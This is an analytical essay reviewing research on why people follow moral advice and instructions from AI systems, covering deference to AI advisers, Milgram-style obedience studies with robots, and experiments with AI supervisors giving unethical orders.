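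A model that gives way less often doesn't necessarily have better judgement. When Kim and Flanigan told their models to judge independently and not conform to outside opinion, the models gave way to only 16.3 per cent of harmful moral nudges, but also to only 17.2 per cent of helpful ones. Asking them to reason briefly before answering raised both figures to about 51 per cent. If an assistant told to judge independently had wrongly advised the seller to keep quiet, she would find it harder to change its advice.

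## Trusting the AI as a moral expert

The seller may have kept quiet because she thought the assistant was better than she was at telling right from wrong, a belief known as perceived moral expertise. Suppose she didn't know whether a private seller ought to mention an old repair. Her assistant had been right about the insurance and the paperwork, so she took its word on this too. She would then have followed its advice without wanting an excuse or someone to blame.

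The argument has two premises:

1. People believe that the AI is better than they are at judging what is right.
2. They follow its advice because they believe this.

People might accept unethical advice from an AI because they trust it as a moral expert. This explanation holds only if they think highly of the AI's moral judgement and follow its advice for that reason. They might admire its judgement and still do as they please, or follow its advice without thinking highly of its judgement. Expertise is also different from the power to command, since an expert can be right without being in charge.

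Unlike the excuse account, this explanation covers the case in which the seller passes on bad advice to a stranger and gains nothing. It also predicts that advice to be honest will influence people as well as advice to lie, because someone who trusts an expert has no reason to listen only when the advice benefits them. And it predicts that people will follow an adviser less after seeing it give terrible advice.

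### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have documented distrust of statistical formulas since the 1950s, even when the formulas match or outperform human experts. This distrust is now called algorithm aversion. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people lose confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Other experiments have found neither tendency.

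People generally seem to trust algorithms with objective questions that data can answer, but hesitate over subjective ones, especially moral ones. The standard reference, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, linked this aversion to a perception that machines have no inner experience. But a machine that makes a moral decision takes that decision away from people, whereas the seller's assistant only advises her. This research also mostly predates chatbots, which can explain their advice in ordinary language.

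### Rating the advice and rating the adviser

The best-known evidence that people think highly of an AI's moral judgement comes from Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two colleagues (2025). They compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that the ratings differed significantly on everything except nuance. In another study by the same team, participants also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to ordinary people's, though by small margins.

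Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that GPT-4o's training data may have overlapped with some of these columns. To avoid this problem, they tested GPT-4 on 20 columns published after its release. Their raters included academics who specialise in ethics, clergy, business students and members of the public. On average, the raters found GPT-4's advice as useful as Appiah's, and when they saw both they chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time.

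None of these raters knew which advice came from an AI, so their answers show that they liked the text, not that they believed an AI is a moral expert. They may also have been responding to how the advice was written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans rated moral explanations without knowing the source, and they rated GPT-4's higher than those of university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style.

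People think less of an adviser when they know it is an AI. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) had 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas about killing one person to save several. Participants then saw a recommendation, with a one-sentence justification, from either a human expert or an AI. The wording was the same, but they trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it in future, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice.

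Even participants who agreed with the AI were less inclined to expect further agreement than those who agreed with a human, as if they thought the AI had been right by luck. But whether participants agreed with the advice mattered far more to their trust than whether the adviser was human or AI. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, agreement explains about 17 to 24 per cent of the remaining variation in trust, and the type of adviser explains 1 to 5 per cent.

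The main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people, helps to reconcile these findings. Some participants read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4 per cent of the dilemmas. Others read advice from both, with the sources labelled, and picked the AI's as more useful 46.8 per cent of the time. Without labels, the figure was 53.7 per cent.

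The jump from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent is hard to interpret, because the first group chose an adviser and the second chose a text. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice is cleaner, and suggests that knowing the source lowers the share of people who choose the AI's advice by about seven percentage points. So people who read an AI's moral advice hold its source against it only slightly, although most would not have asked an AI for advice.

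Some people reject the idea of a moral machine outright. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants who followed the robot's advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) surveyed 695 Americans and found that religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from an AI, mainly because they sought moral guidance from many sources, but also because they saw AI as more of an authority. The data are correlational and concern asking for advice rather than taking it.

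Most of these studies compare the AI with a human expert, but the argument only requires people to think the AI is better than *themselves*. The seller could trust a philosopher more than her assistant and still trust the assistant more than her own judgement. There is some evidence that few people do. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, participants tended to consider themselves more ethical than the other participants and rated ChatGPT's moral authority at only 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 6, so they probably didn't regard it as their moral superior.

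### Deference and weighing reasons

People can learn from an adviser by deferring or by weighing reasons. The seller defers if she decides that silence is acceptable because her assistant said so. She weighs reasons if the assistant points out that any buyer can pay for an inspection and she finds this convincing. The argument from expertise depends on deference, because someone who finds a reason convincing doesn't have to trust whoever offered it.

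She might also do both, finding the point about inspections fairly persuasive and giving it extra weight because it came from her assistant. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) counts this as deference too, as long as the adviser's word carries considerable weight.

To test whether people defer to an adviser they consider an expert or weigh the reasons it gives, experimenters can change either the adviser or the reasons, and Landes and colleagues tried both. If people defer, the same text should persuade them more when they think highly of its source. If they weigh reasons, advice should persuade them less when it gives none.

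### Whether a trusted adviser is more persuasive

In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of either selfish or altruistic advice on each dilemma. The selfish advice about the laptop includes the line "your uncle will likely understand your decision as a smart financial move". GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that the author was a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

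Judgements were 13 to 15 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice, and this effect did not differ significantly between the supposed philosopher and the AI. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, at 57.6 out of 100 compared with 51.1 for the AI.

This is weaker evidence against the importance of trust than it looks. If influence rose in proportion to those reliability ratings, the philosopher's advice would have been an eighth more persuasive, a difference of less than two points. The experiment was far too small to detect a difference of that size, since the margin of error on the difference between advisers is about 11 points either way.

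The second experiment made the difference in trust much larger. Its 490 participants first judged a dilemma about either the laptop or a used car. They then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o instructed to give sensible advice to some participants and useless advice to others. The useless version told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the sensible version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33.

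Everyone then returned to the original dilemma and read the selfish or altruistic advice that GPT-4o had written for the first experiment, now attributed to AdviceAI. If people follow an AI because they think it is an expert, those it had told to dance should have been harder to persuade, but they were not. According to the published regression, selfish advice moved judgements 17.6 points towards the selfish option whether the AI's earlier advice had been sensible or absurd. Altruistic advice moved them the other way, by about 6 points after sensible advice and 11 after absurd advice. When selfish and altruistic advice are combined, the data are consistent with a bad record reducing the AI's influence by at most about a fifth.

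However, participants may have thought better of the absurd chatbot once it said something sensible, since their rating of its quality rose from −33 to about 1 after the final advice. They still rated the reliably sensible version about 30 points higher, but that difference had no visible effect on how much the advice swayed them.

Participants also said they would be more willing to follow the sensible chatbot's advice, although it had not influenced them more. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask only about willingness. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, for example, cites evidence from healthcare that people are more willing to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations if they think it is intelligent. In the donation experiment, too, ratings of the adviser predicted its influence poorly.

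### Advice without reasons

If the adviser's reputation makes so little difference, participants may have been weighing the reasons. The third experiment by Landes and colleagues tested this with 663 people. All of them used the sensible version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice, with one of three kinds of support:

- good reasons, which were those from the earlier experiments
- no reasons, only a recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma
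- absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and may resent being sold for only $200

The bare recommendation moved judgements 6.9 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply that a recommendation with good reasons moved them about 10 points. The difference between the two is not statistically significant, and Landes and colleagues conclude that participants were deferring to the recommendation. A recommendation with absurd reasons moved judgements 6.9 points towards the altruistic option instead.

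The evidence that good reasons add nothing is not very strong. By a rough calculation from the same figures, they could have added as much as seven points, doubling the effect of the recommendation alone. The "good" reasons were also rather poor, so better ones might have had more effect. One was that an extra $100 could pay for future technology upgrades, and participants in the first experiment had rated the selfish advice at only 39 out of 100.

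Nobody in the three experiments answered the dilemma twice without getting advice in between. If people drift towards the altruistic option when they reconsider, the recommendation without reasons was more powerful than it appears, and the absurd reasons did less harm. The researchers also had not predicted the reversal after absurd reasons, so that result needs to be replicated.

Krügel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about reasons with a harder question. Their 1,269 participants read advice from ChatGPT for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, then judged whether pushing was right. The researchers attributed the advice to an unnamed "moral advisor" for some participants and removed the argument for others. The team has since published the study in a journal as *Justification optional*. The table shows how many participants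 thought pushing was right.

| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

These effects are very large, and removing the argument did not shrink them. They may be somewhat inflated, because the analysis excluded anyone who could not afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice, and people who ignored the advice were probably more likely to forget it. The same rule excluded 1,084 of 1,851 participants in the team's earlier experiment, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*.

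Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference between the influence of ChatGPT and that of the moral adviser, but they tested the advice to push and the advice not to push separately. The gaps in the table combine the two, and average 58 points for the moral adviser and about 49 for ChatGPT. In the earlier experiment, the gaps on the same dilemma were 55 and 38 points. Chance might explain either difference alone, but less easily both, so a more authoritative source may have a little more influence. Even so, ChatGPT had most of the moral adviser's influence, although participants didn't see it as much of a moral authority.

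### Why a recommendation might be enough

If neither the adviser's reputation nor its reasons matter much, something else must explain why advice sways people. Landes and colleagues suggest that people ask only whether the advice "seems good enough". If they find no obvious faults, they shift their judgement towards it because an adviser has recommended it. The seller would notice a fault if her assistant told her to keep quiet because the car might be embarrassed, but she would not notice that a fluent paragraph about fair market value leaves out the buyer.

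This account fits all three experiments. A chatbot's earlier nonsense doesn't matter, because people judge each piece of advice separately. Extra reasons don't help advice that has already passed the check, and advice that comes with talk of sentient laptops fails it. But Landes and colleagues proposed the account after seeing the results, and the bad reasons they tested were all obviously bad. A stricter test would use increasingly subtle faults, from sentient laptops to an argument that depends on the unstated assumption that the uncle has agreed to release the seller from the promise. If people make only a cursory check, the subtle fault should barely reduce the advice's influence, even among people who could spot it when asked to look.

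Krügel and colleagues emphasise relief instead. It is unpleasant to think about a dilemma in which every option is bad, and they suggest that advice offers an easy way out. On this view, people would follow almost any adviser and look for a justification afterwards. As evidence, they note that participants who followed ChatGPT rated its advice as more plausible than participants who followed the moral adviser rated theirs, although the words were identical. Among those who read an argument, the ratings were 4.31 and 3.79 out of 6. Krügel and colleagues think that people who knew ChatGPT had little moral authority persuaded themselves that its advice was sound.

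A simpler explanation is that people follow advice if they either respect the adviser or find the advice plausible. Those who follow an adviser with little authority would then mostly be people who found the advice plausible to begin with, and they would have no need to rationalise. The ratings support this explanation. Among everyone who read an argument, including those who rejected the advice, ChatGPT's advice scored 3.95 and the moral adviser's 3.76, so most of the difference disappears.

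People may still be following the advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma, but the support for this explanation is mostly that others have failed. Researchers could test it directly by comparing hard dilemmas with easy ones. Advice should have the largest effect on people who feel torn and hardly any on people who feel sure. It should also make torn people feel better whichever option it recommends, which would show that they wanted relief rather than an excuse. A seller who only wants to stop agonising would be nearly as happy to hear "tell the buyer" as "say nothing", while a seller who wants an excuse would only find "say nothing" useful.

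In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) describes advice as a mental shortcut that saves people the effort of working out a moral problem. In four studies of life-and-death and everyday dilemmas, AI advice influenced participants about as much as human advice did. In the last study, participants decided before receiving advice. They often changed their minds when the advice opposed their decision, especially if they found the advice helpful.

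That last result doesn't clearly support the idea that people use the advice as a shortcut. People who ask themselves whether advice is helpful are evaluating it, at least a little, and people who have just changed their minds have a motive to call the advice helpful. A better test would be to make thinking harder. If people follow advice to save effort, they should rely on it more when they are tired, rushed or trying to remember a string of digits.

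Wolff's results also conflict with the trolley experiment in one respect. Advice to sacrifice one person for the greater good had little effect on Wolff's participants, while advice against it worked reliably. In the trolley experiment, 70 to 78 per cent of those advised to push the stranger approved of doing so. Krügel and colleagues had no group without advice, but most people normally reject pushing, which suggests that such advice can be very effective. They used only one dilemma, however, compared with Wolff's nine, so the footbridge result may not be typical.

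Trust in the adviser did matter in one of Wolff's studies, where participants saw advice from an AI and a human side by side. Those who were more accepting of AI advice were more likely to use it, and those who felt similar to the human adviser were more likely to follow the human. A likely reason is that people with two conflicting pieces of advice need a way to choose between them, whereas a single piece only has to seem good enough. Trust probably also affects whom people consult, since most participants were reluctant to ask ChatGPT about The Ethicist's dilemmas. Experiments that give everyone one piece of advice leave out both decisions, so they may understate the importance of perceived expertise.

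### From judgements to acts

Selfish advice had a small effect on people's judgements in the third experiment by Landes and colleagues. Among participants who received good reasons or none, the average judgement fell from 25.3 to 16.9 on the scale from −50 to 50, so on average they still leaned towards keeping the promise to the uncle after being told to break it. If the advised answer was the selfish end of the scale, their weight of advice was (16.9 − 25.3) / (−50 − 25.3), or about 0.11, well below the 0.41 in the pension experiment. People who regarded the chatbot as a moral expert would presumably have changed their judgements more.

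But a small shift in judgement could matter to someone who was almost undecided. The seller could decide to stay silent because she has become a little less sure that silence is wrong, even if she isn't convinced that it is right.

The participants also had nothing at stake, since they were judging whether somebody else should take an extra $100 and disappoint an uncle who was waiting for a laptop. They may have moved the slider partly because the researchers showed them advice and then asked the same question again, which suggests that a different answer was welcome. A real seller has more to gain by following selfish advice, but also has to disappoint a real person.

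In the main experiment on advice to lie, where money was at stake, participants did not seem to trust the model as a moral expert. If they had, its honest advice should have influenced them as well as its advice to lie, but only the advice to lie had a detectable effect. This comparison isn't decisive, because the honest advice had less room to change behavior. But even participants advised to lie rated over-reporting as inappropriate on average, so they hardly lacked moral knowledge.

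Earlier work by Krügel's team also suggests that self-interest can predict how people treat a machine's output better than trust does. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023), a summary of three projects, reports that users took advantage of a bot's failures rather than correcting them, so they were not deceived about its competence.

Perceived expertise is a more plausible explanation when people don't know the answer. Few people need an expert to tell them that it is false to report a 2 as a 6. The seller's question is harder, since reasonable people disagree about how much a private seller must disclose unasked, and a nurse or an accountant may face questions on which they need advice. Landes and colleagues expect people to be especially ready to defer in fields such as medical ethics, where the details are complicated and the outcomes uncertain, but their experiments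 did not cover such cases.

Their second experiment would be easy to adapt to measure behaviour. Participants could put their own moral questions to a chatbot that answers either sensibly or absurdly, then get the same advice from it to over-report a die roll. If lying rose equally in both groups, perceived expertise would be unlikely to be the reason. If it rose more after sensible answers, the cause could be either perceived expertise or a better excuse to lie, so the researchers would also need groups who gain nothing by lying.

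### When deferring to an adviser is reasonable

Deferring to an adviser is reasonable when a person has grounds to think that the adviser is competent and honest, and no particular reason to doubt the advice in this case. For example, most people who believe that there are more than four phases of matter have never checked. They reasonably accept it because physicists say so.

Many philosophers think that deferring to others is different when the question is a moral one. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so. A person who defers on moral questions may reach the right answer without understanding why it is right, and so be no better prepared for the next question. Landes and colleagues share this worry and add that language models produce likely text without any commitment to its truth.

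Some supporters of artificial moral advisers reply that results matter more than whether the user understands the reasons behind the advice. If an adviser reliably makes better moral decisions than its user, the user will do less harm by deferring to it. This argument is somewhat persuasive when other people bear the consequences. For example, someone buying a used car wants to know that it has been in a collision, and it makes little difference to him whether the seller understands why she should tell him.

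But the reply depends on the adviser being reliable and on the user having some way to know it. Nobody can check moral advice against the facts as they could check a weather forecast, though some failures are easy to see. In December 2022 ChatGPT argued for sacrificing one life to save five in some conversations and against it in others, depending on how Krügel and colleagues worded the question. An adviser that could as easily have said the opposite gives no reason to defer to it. (It had stopped taking sides on the trolley dilemma by the time of their later experiment.)

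By this standard, the participants in Landes and colleagues' second experiment deferred badly. An adviser's record is the main evidence of whether it deserves trust, and a record of recommending potted plants to resolve a dispute at work made no detectable difference to them. Following the final advice would still have been reasonable if its reasons had convinced them, but the third experiment suggests that the reasons had little influence.

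The seller can avoid much of the difficulty by splitting her question in two. Whether the law requires a private seller to disclose an old repair is a factual question, so she can sensibly rely on an assistant with a good record on such questions, or check its answer. She can consider for herself whether it is fair to keep quiet, for instance by asking what she would want to know as the buyer. If she does defer to the assistant on fairness, she should be more careful with advice that favours her. Wrong advice to disclose the collision would cost her £2,000, but wrong advice to hide it would cost the buyer that amount, and he has no say in whether she takes it.

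## Obeying an AI in charge

Suppose again that the seller works for a dealership whose software tells her to keep quiet about the collision. She thinks the buyer ought to know, and she has never seen the software as a moral guide. She keeps quiet anyway, obeying the software because the dealership has put it in charge of sales.

People can have authority because of what they know, like a retired surgeon, or because of the position they hold, like a new manager who knows less than the staff. An expert's word is evidence, so it does not persuade anyone who is sure the expert is mistaken, but people are supposed to follow an order even if they think it is mistaken. If the seller trusted the software's moral judgement, she would come to think that silence was acceptable, but she can obey the software and still think that silence is wrong.

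When an AI can punish people, it is harder to tell whether they are obeying it. A seller who follows the software's order to keep quiet only to protect her bonus is weighing the consequences, and she might do the same for a blackmailer, who has no right to give her orders. Strictly speaking, she obeys only if she acts because the software ordered it. Experiments seldom separate this motive from fear of a penalty, trust in the other party's knowledge or politeness.

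### Milgram's experiments

Most research on obedience builds on experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. Uzelac and Yang describe the procedure in *Obedience to Authority*. Each participant played the teacher in a supposed study of learning. The learner, an actor working with Milgram, sat in the next room and kept giving wrong answers to a memory test. After each mistake, an experimenter in a grey lab coat told the participant to give a stronger electric shock, using a row of 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. Participants did not know the shocks were fake. At 150 volts the learner demanded to be let out, and beyond 315 volts he fell silent. When participants hesitated, the experimenter had four set replies, the first being "Please continue" and the last "You have no other choice, you must go on."

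In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 participants (65 per cent) went up to 450 volts. Across his many versions, that share ranged from 0 to 92.5 per cent. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found an overall rate of 43.6 per cent. Obedience depended on, among other things, how directive and legitimate the experimenter was and how far the experimenter was from the participant.

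Milgram's own explanation was that people yield to authority. He argued that in its presence they enter an "agentic state", seeing themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feeling responsible for what they do. This resembles displacement of responsibility but is a more complete change.

Some of Milgram's own data fit this explanation badly. Many participants trembled, sweated and tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers, so they still cared what they were doing. Milgram also asked participants to divide the responsibility for the learner's suffering, and those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more of it than they gave themselves (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*). Grzyb and Dolinski still defend Milgram's explanation, because participants answered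 afterwards, when they may have begun to blame themselves. In their own experiment, some participants first taught the learner the material, which was meant to make them feel more responsible for his mistakes. Of these, 9 of 40 refused to continue, compared with 4 of 40 who had not taught him, but chance could explain the difference.

### Followers of a shared cause

The main rival explanation, "engaged followership", is that people keep pressing the switches because they identify with the experimenter's cause, the progress of science, and believe they are doing the right thing despite their misgivings. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) cites two of Milgram's results in support. Full obedience fell to 48 per cent when he moved the experiment from Yale to commercial premises, and to 20 per cent when the experimenter had no academic affiliation.

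The experimenter's four replies seem to fit too. The first three were milder, partly appealed to the needs of the experiment, and generally worked. The last, the only outright order, always led to refusal. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from someone in authority can still be a command. They add that the last reply also broke a promise, because participants had heard at the start that they could leave at any time.

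Direct tests of engaged followership have had mixed results. Birney and colleagues asked people to pick an insulting word for each of 30 photographed groups, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park. In the first study, participants who thought they were helping neuroscience completed 22.8 photographs on average, while those who thought they were helping social science completed 18.1. A second study found a similar difference, but a third did not. Picking a rude word for a photograph injures no one, so the task is also a weak substitute for giving electric shocks.

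Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) used simulated shocks in *Doubting the power of prestige* and found that it made no significant difference whether the experiment took place at a university, or whether participants thought it was for science or for marketing. Kaposi and Sumeghy's analysis of Milgram's tapes also fits the theory poorly. According to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026), participants who went to the end broke the rules of the memory test more than those who quit, most often by reading out questions over the learner's screams. People devoted to the science would presumably have followed its procedure more carefully.

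People may also have continued because they dreaded confronting the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski describe an analysis by Raphaël Künstler that sorted the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether participants had to confront the experimenter to stop. On average, about 55 per cent went to the end in versions that required a confrontation, compared with about 11 per cent in those that didn't.

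These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If people obey because they yield to authority, an AI will influence them only if they accept that it has some right to give orders. If they obey because they believe in a cause, the AI only has to serve that cause. A nurse might follow a hospital's scheduling system because she believes in the hospital's work, without thinking of the system as her superior. If people obey mostly to avoid an awkward confrontation, software should have little influence on them, because few people worry about being rude to it.

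### Robots that give orders

*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) describes a University of Manitoba experiment that tested whether a robot could pressure people into boring work. Participants were asked to rename files, changing the ending from .jpg to .png, for up to 80 minutes. The experimenter was either a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat or a 58-centimetre humanoid robot with a childlike voice, which a hidden operator controlled from another room. Whenever participants tried to quit, the experimenter urged them to continue with increasingly insistent prompts modelled on Milgram's.

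With the human in charge, 86 per cent of participants continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46 per cent with the robot in charge. The researchers had told everyone three times that they were free to leave, so nobody faced a penalty for stopping. *Can robots be managers, too?*, which two of the researchers wrote for the World Economic Forum, describes how participants argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some who carried on said afterwards that they had suspected the robot was broken.

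The human had an advantage in the comparison because they looked like an authority and the robot looked like a toy, but the robot's appearance may not explain much of the gap in obedience. In a later experiment from the same laboratory, 38 per cent of people obeyed a disc-shaped cleaning robot and 50 per cent obeyed a machine resembling a computer server.

*Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) again used electric shocks, but with only ten buttons and a 150-volt limit to protect the participants. A professor gave the orders to 20 people and a humanoid robot gave them to another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed every button. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the others refused late, at the seventh and ninth buttons with the professor and both at the eighth with the robot.

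Identical results don't establish that the robot had as much authority as the professor. If 18 of 20 people obey, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate of obedience is about 68 to 99 per cent. The margin of error for the difference between the two groups is about 21 percentage points either way. The professor's figure is fairly secure, because Grzyb and Dolinski later found the same rate, 36 of 40, with a human experimenter and the usual procedure, but the robot's figure is based on only 20 people.

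It was also a fairly easy test. In the most comparable version of Milgram's experiment, 82.5 per cent of participants went past 150 volts. If nearly everyone obeys a human up to that point, most people may still obey a robot that far, even if it has somewhat less authority.

Some of the same researchers then repeated the file-renaming experiment with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), they report that 63 per cent obeyed the robot and 75 per cent obeyed a human. They call the robot's rate "notably lower", but SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* quotes Maj calling it "slightly lower". An experiment would need about 230 people in each group, many more than the Polish shock experiment had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points.

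People also worked more slowly for the robot. They renamed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for the human, and took 82 seconds per file rather than 23. A few people who hardly worked at all probably raised the average time per file, which was about three and a half times as long even though the number of files was only 37 per cent lower. Some people seem to have stayed in their seats without doing much, which is only a weak form of obedience.

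Other experiments have also produced conflicting results. Kerstin Haring and others had a human or robot coach urge people to keep searching blurry radar images for targets. People carried on for about 28 minutes with the human but only about 10 with the robot. Tanja Schneeberger and others gave people up to 18 embarrassing tasks, such as doing the chicken dance. About 45 per cent completed all of them, whether the instructions came from a virtual character or from a human on a video call.

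### Orders to penalise a single parent

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott ran the most relevant experiments on unethical instructions. They recruited 1,848 people for four online experiments and analysed the answers of 1,701.

In the first, participants imagined working in the personnel department of a company in financial trouble. They had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old assistant who earned $38,500 and was the single parent of a two-year-old. After they named a figure, their supervisor told them that single parents tend to miss more work, so the cut should be larger than average, at $4,151. The supervisor was either a human personnel specialist called Alex Davie or an AI program called CompNet. The researchers told participants that the supervisor also decided their performance ratings, promotions and pay rises, to make clear that this was an instruction.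 A separate group of 151 people rated the instruction as immoral, at 2.1 on a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right).

Participants then gave a final figure. Lanz and colleagues measured adherence like weight of advice, as the share of the distance to the supervisor's figure that each person moved. The average was 0.31 for the human and 0.24 for the AI. Someone who had first proposed a cut of $1,000 was $3,151 away from the instruction. With average adherence, that person would raise the cut to about $1,977 for the human ($1,000 + 0.31 × $3,151) and about $1,756 for the AI. Jamie would lose about $220 less under the AI supervisor, but still some $750 more than the participant had originally thought right.

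The instruction may not have caused all of that increase. People tend to drift towards any number they have just seen, and the experiment had no group that reconsidered their figure without hearing from a supervisor. It also had no group that received the same message as advice. The experiment shows that a human supervisor moved people further than an AI one, but not how much of either effect came from the supervisor being in charge.

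One exploratory result suggests that participants did not fully accept the AI as a boss. Lanz and colleagues used a machine-learning method to look for people who treated the human and AI supervisors most differently. The strongest predictor was a general tendency to obey superiors without arguing, and people with a stronger tendency differed more in how they treated the two. If they had seen CompNet as a superior like any other, they should have been among the most willing to follow it.

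The fourth experiment involved real payments, or so participants thought. Each of them believed that a partner, an unemployed single parent, was about to do a one-minute concentration task, and recommended a bonus of between 0 and 100 cents for that person. A human or AI "survey instructor" then told them that single parents of young children are often tired, and that the bonus should be 8 cents. Average adherence was 0.40 for the human and 0.29 for the AI. Someone who had first recommended 50 cents would go down to about 33 cents for the human and 38 for the AI. (In reality, the researchers had invented the partner's profile, and everyone received the full bonus on offer.)

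The payments make this experiment more realistic, but also a less pure test of obedience. Participants could earn up to 20 cents if their recommendation matched how well the partner actually did. The instructor presented 8 cents as a prediction, based on experience if the instructor was human and on data if it was an AI. Some people may have moved towards that figure because they thought it was a good forecast. The instructor had much less power over participants than the imagined supervisor in the first experiment, yet adherence was no lower.

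### Perceived mind

Lanz and colleagues suspected that people follow an AI supervisor less than a human one because they perceive it as having less of a mind, meaning less ability to think, plan and feel. In the first experiment, participants explained their decisions in writing. The researchers used a language model to convert these explanations into numbers, then checked which of four beliefs about the supervisor the numbers best predicted. The correlation was highest for perceived mind, at 0.28, but almost as high for the belief that the supervisor was prejudiced, at 0.27. It was much lower for fear that the supervisor would take revenge, at 0.09.

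Two further experiments used descriptions and recorded voices to vary how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have. The second experiment compared an AI that had a human name, a human-sounding voice and a supposed ability to feel emotions with one that had a robotic voice and no emotions. The third compared a human supervisor who was compassionate and good at planning with one who struggled with both.

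| Supervisor | Perceived mind (1 to 7) | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Human | 4.37 | 0.37 |
| AI, more mind | 3.29 | 0.27 |
| AI, less mind | 2.47 | 0.27 |
| **Third experiment** | | |
| Human, more mind | 5.06 | 0.42 |
| Human, less mind | 3.60 | 0.26 |
| AI | 2.66 | 0.27 |

Participants followed the compassionate planner, the human supervisor who seemed to have more of a mind, much more than the cold, disorganised one. But making the AI seem more like a mind did not change how much participants followed it. They also followed the AI about as much as the cold human, even though they thought that human had more of a mind than the AI.

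The null result for the AI supervisors is not quite conclusive. In the first experiment, each extra point of perceived mind was associated with 0.09 more adherence. The two AIs differed by 0.82 points in perceived mind, so adherence should have been about 0.07 higher for the more humanlike one. The observed difference was zero, with a margin of error of roughly 0.07, so the data only just count against an effect of that size.

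The descriptions also changed how competent and well-meaning the human supervisors seemed, which could explain their effect on adherence whatever participants thought about minds. People have good reason to discount what they hear from a boss who can't plan ahead or think things through. A boss known for compassion who still wants a single parent to take a larger pay cut may seem to have a reason that participants haven't heard. Lanz and colleagues raise a similar possibility about the main comparison, that participants imagined the human supervisor knew something about Jamie from private conversations.

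### When the AI supervisor recommends doing good

In six experiments in China, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, found that people follow an AI supervisor's ethical recommendations less readily than a human's. This suggests that objection to wrongdoing doesn't explain why people follow an AI supervisor's unethical instructions less. Participants imagined working for a company whose human or AI manager recommended volunteering, walking for charity or donating money. They gave a figure before and after the recommendation, and Xu and colleagues scored compliance as Lanz and colleagues did.

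The AI manager had less influence than the human manager in nearly every comparison. When the recommendation was to walk 14,000 steps a day for charity, compliance was 0.45 for the AI and 0.64 for the human. When it was to give a colleague's family 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus, compliance was 0.67 for the AI and 1.02 for the human. So an AI supervisor's weaker influence over bad behaviour probably reflects a weaker influence over moral matters in general, rather than people being especially alert to wrongdoing when an AI proposes it.

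Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to fear of being judged. In the experiment about the colleague's family, participants rated how much they worried that the manager would look down on them if they performed poorly. The average was 4.25 out of 7 for the human manager and 3.83 for the AI. But in the statistical analysis, this fear accounted for only about 0.04 of the 0.35 gap in compliance.

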